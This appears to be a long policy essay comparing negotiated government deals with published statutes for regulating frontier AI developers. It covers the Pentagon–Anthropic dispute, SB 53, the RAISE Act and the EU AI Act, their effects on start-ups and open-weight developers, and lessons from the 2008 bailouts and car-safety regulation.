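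The majority's theory also applies to every other supplier. OpenAI and Google also shape their new models in training, and could build in limits that the Pentagon dislikes. Anthropic differed in having openly refused the Pentagon's demands. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. She read "manipulate" as requiring subversion or deceit, so the word would not cover a contractor that was honest about its restrictions.

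### One government as customer, tester and regulator

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over contract terms, CAISI was testing Anthropic's models by agreement. In June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to force two of the company's models off the market. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models the June executive order covers. So an official in a department that has banned Anthropic and buys from its competitors helps decide how closely the government examines every developer's models.

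This arrangement lets a dispute in one role spread to the others. After Trump's post, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear misuse, issued stop-work orders to the company. Lin's order does not say whether the stop-work orders affected work on that filter.

Negotiated arrangements can also make companies less candid. Michael's case against Anthropic included a question that an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A company that sees a question treated as a security risk will ask fewer questions, and may be less willing to tell government testers about its own doubts.

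Combining the roles has some merit. Agencies that use a model learn things about it that a tester might miss, and military and nuclear experts bring knowledge that CAISI lacks. Different parts of the government also treated Anthropic differently. While the Pentagon's ban stood, White House officials held talks with Amodei in April that Anthropic described as productive, and news reports said the NSA had begun using Mythos. These divisions gave Anthropic a way back into government work, but it depended on which officials happened to want its technology.

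Lin refused to treat the government as an ordinary customer. Courts apply a balancing test when government employees or contractors say they were punished for speech. She held that the test did not apply here and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

### Control over access

Just Security's essay on the "Chokepoint State", published soon after the June order, offers a general theory of such cases. It builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who define the "chokepoint effect" as a powerful state's ability to control others' access to crucial points in a network. The essay argues that the second Trump administration governs by seizing such points and using them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

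The June order exercises control through trusted partners' early access to the most capable models. The essay argues that leading developers have a reason to cooperate, because official approval makes them look responsible while they "guard the door" against competitors. They also help write the framework, and the order mentions no other participants outside government. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of being selected as trusted partners. The essay takes this advice as a sign of patronage, in which access depends on relationships.

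Later events support the theory only in part. The GPT-5.6 preview was close to the essay's prediction, in that government-approved customers got a powerful model first. But the government's harshest measure fell on Anthropic, one of the leading companies that should have benefited under the theory. The reported exemption for open-weight models also leaves rivals a way to reach the market that officials don't control. There is stronger evidence that officials gained power over leading companies than that those companies used officials to shut out rivals.

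The essay's argument does not clearly favour uniform rules either. According to the essay, making the review mandatory would only lock in the same dynamics, presumably because the same companies would shape the mandatory review.

Alondra Nelson, who was acting head of the White House science office under President Biden, made a related argument before any of these disputes became public. Nelson (2026) argues in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, a January article in Science, that the Trump administration only appears to deregulate AI. It rescinded Biden's safety policies, but it also moved to override state laws, took stakes in private companies, and used immigration controls and research funding to steer the field. Nelson objects that these methods put executive discretion ahead of public accountability.

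The summer's events support this fairly well. The administration repealed a reporting duty as burdensome, then shut down a product by sending a letter. Officials with wide discretion can use it fairly, but repealing a published rule also removes the standard that outsiders would use to check whether officials had treated two companies alike.

### The case for treating companies differently

Officials can justify some differences in treatment. Models differ in what they can do, and companies differ in how well they secure them, so an identical rule for every developer would be too strict for some or too lax for others. Officials may also have reasons for a decision that come from intelligence sources they cannot reveal. And if a dangerous flaw turns up in one model, they should not wait to act until the government can write a rule for all models.

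The Pentagon's defenders add that a military supplier is a special case. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander does need to know that a system will work. That is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to ban a company that sells boots to the army from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

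The general defence is also right, but it justifies treating companies differently only where the differences between them are real. Officials who rely on it should be willing to explain those differences, if necessary in private to a judge or a congressional committee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that in the Fable 5 case, even Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

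### Favouritism and capture under uniform rules

A company that wants special treatment under a uniform rule can try to get it written into the rule's definitions. A possible example is OpenAI's request that California accept a federal safety agreement in place of the state's own rules. The exception would have applied to every developer, but at the time only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements with CAISI. Rivals could still have qualified by signing the EU's code of practice.

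Large companies can also help turn their own practices into law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that they often promote standards that mirror those practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. The paper also argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. SB 53 partly fits this description, since it requires safety frameworks that the leading developers had already published. But its revenue threshold spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, so it is a poor example of a law that burdens rivals.

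The most direct evidence on capture comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in 9. The effect of the industry's status on officials and the industry's influence on the media each came up in 7.

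The study records what experts believe about influence and can't show how often influence changed a law, but it helps to separate capture from favouritism. Weak regulation benefits all the big developers at the public's expense, whereas favouritism benefits one developer at another's. The campaign against California's stronger 2024 bill fits the experts' main worry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how leading Democrats in Congress joined in presenting the bill as a threat to innovation. The campaign resulted in a veto that spared every large developer.

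Private negotiation gives companies at least as much scope for this kind of influence. A company in talks with CAISI or the White House supplies much of the information, and no rival or campaign group is present to contradict it.

Enforcement leaves more room for favouritism, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out deserves consideration. California's Attorney General is not known to have sued Anthropic, whose model got into three outside organisations without permission. But OpenAI's incident was more conspicuous. Outsiders can at least compare the two cases, because both incidents and the law are public.

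A general law can also give officials as much discretion as a deal does. Both of the Pentagon's designations and the export controls relied on laws or regulations that apply to everyone, but their broad wording let officials act against one company. A uniform rule protects companies from favouritism only if it is specific enough for a court to find that officials have misused it.

### What a disfavoured company can do

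A company has the fewest legal remedies when officials make a request rather than issue an order. In June, OpenAI had no order to challenge, and the White House insisted that no permission was required or granted, so a judge would have struggled to find a decision to review.

An order to one company is easier to contest, but the process is slow. Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026, and waited more than five months for Lin's final judgment. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that the cancelled contracts could be worth hundreds of millions or billions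 of dollars. It is unlikely to recover such losses by winning, because the main statute for challenging federal agencies does not provide for damages.

Anthropic's court victory also had limited effect. MeriTalk reports that Lin's ruling covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but it did not oblige the Pentagon to buy from the company. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports Michael saying afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He was right, because the other designation stood. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, given that it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases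 since 2018.

Export controls are even harder to challenge in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the usual law on judicial review, so a company mostly has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

Under California's SB 53, the state has to prove a violation in court before a developer pays anything, and the developer can keep selling its model in the meantime. In the EU, a company can ask the courts to cancel or reduce a fine under the AI Act. A company that thinks the authorities have singled it out still has a difficult case, since American courts usually require proof that officials deliberately treated similar companies differently for an improper reason. But it can point to a published standard and to competitors who did the same thing. A company that officials leave off a list of trusted partners has neither,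 and may never find out that anyone considered it.

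## How do new and open-weight developers fare under each approach?

A new developer generally fares better under the published statutes than under the American deals. It can look up whether a statute covers it, and the California and New York laws spare companies with modest revenue most of the work. Under the deals, it may not know which models worry the government or whom to ask. Exempting small companies does carry a safety risk, since one of them could build a dangerous model. The federal review framework apparently leaves out open-weight developers, and people in the industry disagree about whether that helps them.

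### A newcomer looks for a deal

Suppose a start-up has trained a closed model that is unusually good at hacking, and wants the government to review it before launch, as the leading companies do.

The start-up would first want to know whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. The threshold is classified, so the start-up can't check this itself or design its next model to stay below it. The reported definition covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the White House's August briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term.

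Getting a meeting with officials could also be hard. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, while other reports put the number above ten. Either way, most of the industry was absent. Semafor pointed out that if the text stayed private, companies that missed the briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in. They would have to accept or decline terms they might not have read.

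The start-up might ask CAISI for a testing agreement instead. The five companies known to have one are all among the best-funded in the industry, and nothing in the announced terms entitles anyone else to one. CAISI can't test every model on its budget, so it makes sense to begin with the most capable ones. A newcomer could hire a private evaluator but would miss the classified tests and the military and nuclear expertise that make government testing valuable.

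A review would also disrupt a small company more than a large one. Officials reportedly want to review models that are nearly ready for launch. They would keep each model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, log all access and limit its use by the developer's own employees. Google could move its engineers to another model for a month, but a start-up with only one model might have little for its engineers to do, just when it needed to start earning money.

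A start-up might also want to become a trusted partner, which would give it early access to other companies' models, so that it can test its own defences against the newest hacking tools. But under the June order, the developer of a model can help officials choose its partners, so an established company could influence whether a future competitor gets access. The order's stated aim of protecting critical infrastructure also favours banks and power companies over AI start-ups.

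No start-up is publicly known to have been refused a review, so officials may be more accommodating than the written terms suggest, but a newcomer still has to rely on their goodwill.

### The fear of "government-approved" models

In August 2026, companies that work with open-weight models told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model for review, or what would happen if they did. Some people argued that being left out could hurt these companies, because customers might switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". Smaller and open-source labs also worried that agreeing safety frameworks with a few dominant companies could entrench closed models.

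Others thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. An open-weight developer would not have to wait 30 days, accept limits on its own staff or send people to Washington.

The second view seems stronger for now. The fear depends on customers knowing which models the government has reviewed, and an unannounced review gives a company little to advertise. The government also took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market overnight, which may have made some customers more interested in models they can download and keep.

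This could change if companies started advertising their reviews, or if banks and government departments started requiring them from suppliers. An open-weight developer would then need a review it might be unable to get. The government could easily remove most of this risk by publishing whether such developers can opt in.

The exemption creates a bigger problem for safety. Nolan notes that it seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have come close to the American frontier. CAISI can test these models only after release, when nobody can recall them.

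### Whom the statutes leave out

A new developer can find the statutory thresholds in an afternoon.

| Law | Model threshold | Company threshold | Who escapes the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Smaller models, and companies with less revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Same | As in California, plus academic research at New York colleges and a state-backed research consortium |
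| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the AI Office | None | Smaller models that the AI Office has not designated |

The EU's threshold covers many more newcomers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the California and New York laws, but the EU would presume that its model belonged in the strictest category. If it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have light duties in both states and the full set in the EU.

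CSIS shows that the choice of compute threshold greatly affects how many developers a rule covers. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded that in practice the American thresholds would cover only xAI and OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because it relies on outside estimates of training compute and more powerful models have come out since.

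According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, in this case a frontier model. The March 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and removed the distillation clause. It also dropped a yearly independent audit, which would probably have been one of the law's larger costs.

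The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) places lighter duties on companies below the revenue line and applies its main penalty clause only to large developers. A small developer that never published its transparency report would break the law without risking the $1 million fine.

Many newcomers start from someone else's open-weight model instead of training their own. Both state laws count original training and later fine-tuning towards the threshold, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. But the statutes define a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that lightly adapts another company's model therefore seems to fall outside these laws, though no court has confirmed this. The European Commission has issued guidelines on when a company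 that modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider, but they are not binding (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

California and New York give open-weight developers no special treatment. Both states' laws define deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights triggers the same duties as selling access. An article of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. According to a recital of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, early notice is especially important for open-source models because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

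The EU uses a single numerical threshold, but its system is not fully predictable. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology advances. A provider above the threshold can also try to show that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, according to a recital quoted by another law firm, Hannes Snellman. If a start-up with a large but harmless model can afford the lawyers and technical experts to make that case, it could benefit from the exception, in effect negotiating individually under a uniform rule.

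### Rich start-ups with no revenue

Revenue is a poor measure of what a new AI company can build. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to found Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers. Nolan reports that its investors include Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is also providing computing resources for at least the first year. A company like this could conceivably train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations while it still had little revenue. It would then have only the lighter duties in California, unless Alphabet controlled it, in which case Alphabet's revenue would count too.

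The revenue test is also based on the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue grew from $100 million to $2 billion in one year would stay exempt until the next, even though its model might spread fastest during the year of growth.

California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions could fix this. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, the review must recommend updates so that the definition of a large frontier developer covers "well-resourced" developers, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. A test based on spending would fit the word "well-resourced" better than one based on revenue, but outsiders would find it harder to check because private companies rarely publish what they spend on training.

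### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a threshold based on spending. Under their approach, known as entity-based regulation, a law applies to a company because of what the company is like, and then covers its risky activities as a whole. Their example is a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

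Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is a bad guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which did better when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law that applied only above that threshold would miss models like o1-mini, as well as systems made up of hundreds of small models working together.

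Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data or to redo a failed part of a training run. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

A threshold based on dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities, though it might seem more direct. Discouraging that search is a serious drawback because companies do much of the testing that anyone relies on.

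Entity-based regulation also covers risks that don't come from any particular model. A company might fail to stop a spy from stealing a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Bank regulation is a useful precedent, because American law often regulates banks by their size and other characteristics.

A newcomer would benefit from a high spending threshold because it could tell from its own budget whether the law applied. A large company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the small number of frontier developers would make this easy to spot. SB 53 is already partly entity-based, since it has a revenue test and its safety frameworks cover internal governance as well as models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate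 step.

### When an exempt company builds something dangerous

The main objection to entity-based regulation applies to any exemption for small companies. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a company well behind the frontier could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and a law aimed at the biggest spenders would not cover that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure, and they warn that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

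California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern when he vetoed the state's stronger bill in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. An early version of SB 53 addressed this by requiring the Attorney General to report to the legislature if developers with fewer resources came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Legislators would then have had to pass another law to cover those developers. The final version dropped the clause.

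The EU's power to designate smaller models is a better safeguard because officials can use it without waiting for legislation. It brings back some of the discretion that makes deals risky for newcomers, since a start-up that has stayed below the published threshold can still be covered. That seems acceptable if officials have to give reasons that a court can review. California's approach is easier on start-ups, but it relies on the legislature noticing a dangerous small model in time.

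### An invented example of compliance costs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that complying with a rule costs any company $5 million a year, mostly for staff to write documents, run assessments and handle incident reports. Negotiating individually with the government costs $2 million per model in legal advice, travel and technical staff, and each company releases two models a year. The table shows the annual cost and its share of revenue.

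| Annual revenue | Rule for every company | Rule only above $500 million | Individual negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million (10%) | Nothing | $4 million (8%) |
| $500 million | $5 million (1%) | Nothing | $4 million (0.8%) |
| $50 billion | $5 million (0.01%) | $5 million (0.01%) | $4 million (0.008%) |

A rule without a threshold costs the smallest company a share of its revenue a thousand times larger than the share it costs the largest. With a threshold, the smallest company pays nothing, though under the real state laws it would still have the lighter duties if its model were large enough. The middle company also pays nothing, but it would owe the full $5 million if it earned one dollar more. Because that is 1% of revenue, it probably wouldn't persuade a growing company to stay small.

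The invented prices make negotiation look slightly cheaper than the universal rule in this example, which also leaves out delay. If a 30-day review held up a model that provided all of the smallest company's revenue, about $4.1 million of sales would arrive late or not at all, bringing the total cost to around 16% of revenue. The largest company has other products to sell. If the delayed model provided a tenth of its revenue, the delay would affect about $411 million of sales, or 0.8% of its revenue.

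A small company might spend less than this on negotiation because officials would have less to ask of it. At $500,000 a year, negotiation would cost the smallest company 1% of its revenue, much less than the universal rule would but more than an exemption. The company could also save the money by refusing to negotiate, but it would risk receiving an order like the one Anthropic got in June.

So a newcomer's costs depend more on whether a rule has a threshold than on whether the government chooses rules or deals. The example counts only companies' costs, though. An exemption that saves a start-up $5 million would leave the public worse off if the skipped assessment would have revealed a serious danger.

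Cooley thinks one compliance programme could largely serve both California and New York, so a second state law need not double compliance costs. But New York also charges large developers for the cost of running its scheme. The law, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), calls for "pro rata shares" without saying how to calculate them. If the state divided the cost equally, a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold would pay as much as Google.

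### Market concentration after Europe's data protection law

There is not yet good evidence on how frontier AI laws affect new companies, but researchers have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They started with the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and had more than 27,000 left after removing duplicates and sites they could not scan. Software visited each site 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers' systems the site contacted.

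One week after the law took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly would score 10,000. The index for all suppliers rose 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely, it rose 25%.

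These scores are low because websites use many suppliers at once and the index combines very different services. The direction of the change is more informative. When sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among suppliers other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, but concentration in advertising was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues trust the one-week figures more because the use of suppliers had been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect.

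The study also lacked a clean control group, since the law affected how foreign sites treated Europeans too, and it had only one scan from before the deadline. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the study mostly shows how websites reacted to the threat of enforcement. It measured market shares, not prices, and did not count how many new suppliers entered the market. Johnson and colleagues cite research linking the GDPR to lower venture capital investment in European technology companies, which bears more directly on entry.

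Other studies have broadly similar findings. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes that the law put small and medium-sized companies at a growing disadvantage. But the evidence it cites includes the 17% rise, which was the one-week figure. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined 5,790 affected websites and found that small ones were vulnerable, although the effect did not change steadily with size.

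The GDPR is an imperfect guide to SB 53. It has no comparable revenue threshold, and it gave websites a legal reason to choose their suppliers carefully. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large suppliers because they expected better products or better legal compliance. SB 53 puts its duties on the developer, so a business that uses a small company's model has no similar reason to switch to a larger one. The GDPR evidence is more relevant to the fear that open-weight developers expressed in August. If customers came to see government review as protection against legal or political trouble, they might choose a large company's reviewed model even though no rule required it.

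## When does a deal work better than a rule?

A deal works better than a rule when officials have to act within days, or when they know too little to write a rule that would last. Its advantage shrinks when the same problem recurs, because officials have to negotiate each time and outsiders struggle to compare the deals. Frontier AI changes fast, but each new model raises much the same questions. Deals therefore make the most sense as a stopgap while a legislature or agency writes a rule.

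### What deals do well

Deals are usually faster. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) points out that CAISI can test models before release without any new law, and supports a proposal that companies share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before launch. Federal rules can take far longer. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

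Not every rule is that slow. SB 53 took effect about three months after California enacted it. Speed can also carry risks. Loesel warns that officials who vet each model before release can extract concessions because they can hold up a company's revenue. They might first ask for guardrails against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel says China's algorithm registration system became a licensing regime in much this way. Loesel's view that voluntary testing avoids this danger dates from May 2026, a month before the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

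A deal is also easier to fit to a technology that nobody can predict. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They add that governments find it hard to change course once they have committed to a way of regulating. But a deal is easy to revise only if both sides want to. OpenAI's memorandum with California, for instance, cannot end unless both parties consent.

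Private talks let both sides use information they can't publish. Officials can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and a company can explain its safeguards without helping its competitors. Secret tests are also harder to game. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's history of NHTSA, explains how the agency ran into the problem of gameable tests with self-driving cars. If it specified one standard test environment, a company could easily program a car to pass, and the result would reveal little about how the car handled other roads.

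There is a good argument for secret tests, but it does not justify secret or bespoke terms. A published rule could require every developer above some threshold to submit its models to tests that officials do not disclose in advance. The EU's AI Office already has the power to evaluate models itself.

The best argument for deals may be that they let officials learn before writing a rule. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. Testing agreements can help, because officials learn something from each test about what a rule should require. But Winter and Bullock also warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

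The United States has followed only part of this advice. CAISI got access to the models but little money. It stopped publishing in June, so what its staff learn has not reached the state legislators writing rules. A reporting law can also produce knowledge about every company it covers.

### The rescues of 2008

*The Dealmaking State* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2016), the fullest analysis of government by deal, examines the financial crisis. It describes the purest form of government by deal as a programme that officials carry out through a series of customised agreements with private companies. In March 2008, officials arranged the sale of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, to JPMorgan with $30 billion of government support. In September they took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but let shareholders keep part of their stake. Shareholders in the insurer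 AIG had to give up control of the company to the government.

Davidoff Solomon and Zaring think this approach worked. By one estimate they cite, the government paid out $623 billion in the bailouts and got back about $698 billion. They caution that this profit may not have justified the risk, since the investments could have failed. They also note that the American economy recovered better than Europe's. Speed was very important because a bank could collapse long before an agency had finished a rule. Judges also gave officials latitude, and courts in New York and Delaware refused to intervene in the sale of Bear Stearns.

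The drawback of these deals was that they bypassed the public comment and court review that a rule normally goes through. Outsiders learned of each deal only after the parties had signed it, too late to object. Legal challenges were also unlikely, because a competitor harmed by a deal might prefer to seek its own, and a company that had signed one might fear reprisals if it sued.

Haste also caused trouble later. Officials kept renegotiating the terms for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which led to litigation, and eight years later the government still hadn't found a way to exit its investment.

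Davidoff Solomon and Zaring are much more sceptical of deals made in ordinary times. They argue that governments use these deals less to act quickly than to get around the legislature and the usual procedure. Officials in 2008 at least looked for a statute that allowed what they wanted to do, whereas a government that makes deals routinely may settle the terms and find a legal justification afterwards. They expect such deals to produce "randomness and uncertainty" if they lack basic procedures and openness. They would accept deals outside a crisis only under controls such as public disclosure.

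Posner and Vermeule, two other legal scholars, consider it practically inevitable that legislators and judges will hand power to the executive in a serious crisis. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring largely agree that power goes to the executive, but they think the law still shaped how officials used it. On both accounts, calling something an emergency gives officials much more freedom, so it is important to know whether the emergency is real.

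### Is frontier AI an emergency?

Frontier AI does share some features with a banking crisis. Millions of people can have access to a flawed model at once. Officials may also face a kind of danger that no existing rule describes. If they learned that a model on sale could help someone shut down a power grid, it would be absurd to wait for public comments on a new rule before acting.

Most of what the government negotiated in 2026 was less urgent than that. Companies plan model launches well in advance. The questions were also predictable. A banking crisis eventually ends, but AI companies are expected to keep releasing models, and officials will want to know about the hacking ability of each one.

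The 2008 deals had more urgency to justify them than the 2026 reviews did, and the government was also more open about them. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring write that it mostly disclosed the terms of its rescues as soon as it had agreed them, and that people immediately scrutinised those terms. By early December 2026, the White House had apparently still not published its framework for reviewing AI models.

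An emergency can speed up legislation too. In September 2008 the Treasury asked Congress for power to spend some $700 billion on mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on September 29, share prices fell sharply, and Congress soon passed a law. The law did not end dealmaking. *A Return to ‘Regulation by Deal’?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that a later finance bill gave the Federal Reserve so much discretion that firm-by-firm arrangements could return. A statute can replace deals only if it settles the questions that officials would otherwise negotiate.

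A dangerous flaw in a model already on sale can be an emergency for a few days, but the routine review of new models is not one. Even for emergencies, a legislature can decide in advance what officials may do. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the market, so officials there would not need to improvise a legal basis.

### If all regulation is negotiated

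Sharon Yadin argues in The Regulatory Review that all regulation rests on agreement, so she would question whether the choice between deals and rules matters this much. Regulators and companies negotiate before a rule exists, while an agency drafts it, and when the agency supervises or punishes companies. Yadin calls both strict commands and voluntary codes "inherently soft" because their content is equally negotiable.

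Yadin's best example is Meta's settlement with the government over Facebook users' privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The general law banned unfair or deceptive business practices. In the settlement, Meta agreed to review the privacy of every new product, run a data security programme and set up an independent privacy committee of its board. Yadin argues that the settlement essentially rewrote the law for the largest social media platform, with the general law only as background.

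Yadin concedes that the type of rule matters in some ways, for instance because a strict rule may give a regulator a reputation for firmness.

### Fifty years of car safety

Another of Yadin's examples is American car safety, and Mashaw and Harfst's history of NHTSA partly supports her. Congress created the agency in 1966 to force carmakers to adopt safer technology, and until 1974 it worked mainly by writing rules. Carmakers resisted fiercely, and the agency lost heavily in court. The courts were much more willing to uphold recalls, in which a manufacturer has to fix a defect in cars it has already sold. By the mid-1980s, NHTSA had largely switched from rules to recalls.

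When NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, under pressure from Congress, it mostly required technology that carmakers had already adopted. Its 2007 standard for electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, set a level that 98% of existing systems met. Nobody sued over such rules. NHTSA also began to rely on guidelines and voluntary agreements.

Unlike Yadin, Mashaw and Harfst think the choice of instrument mattered a great deal, and that the agency based its choices more on what courts and politicians would tolerate than on what would save the most lives. In some years more cars were recalled than were sold new, yet recalls had no demonstrable effect on overall safety. Airbags were ready for mass use many years before the rule that spread them took effect, and in the meantime thousands of people died whom airbags might have saved. That delay is evidence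 against the view that industry and government would have reached the same result under any instrument.

The recall story should worry anyone who liked the speed of the Fable 5 directive. It is legally and politically easier to act against one product after something has gone wrong than to write a rule for products that don't exist yet. This explains why governments prefer to act this way, but it is not evidence that doing so makes people safer.

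### Faster promises, stronger rules

Automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself to avoid a crash, is a closer comparison. In 2015, ten carmakers agreed with NHTSA and an insurance industry institute to make the feature standard on new cars by 2022. No court could enforce the agreement. Mark Rosekind, who then ran NHTSA, told a Senate committee that such agreements could bring results three to four years sooner than rules.

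A binding rule can take years to come into force. Congress ordered one on automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2021, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Carmakers' main trade association sued over the rule in January 2025, and *Feds Sued Over AEB Rule* (F&I and Showroom, 2025) reports that it pointed to what its members had already done voluntarily. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026).

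The rule's deadline now looks likely to fall nine years after the agreement's, but the rule is strict. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, a two-year delay could eventually mean about 720 more deaths, although the benefits would build up slowly as new cars replaced old ones.

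All ten carmakers made the same promise in the braking agreement, so it was not a bespoke deal, and the comparison is evidence about voluntary and binding rules. Making a rule voluntary can save years, but it may also limit the rule to what companies are already willing to do.

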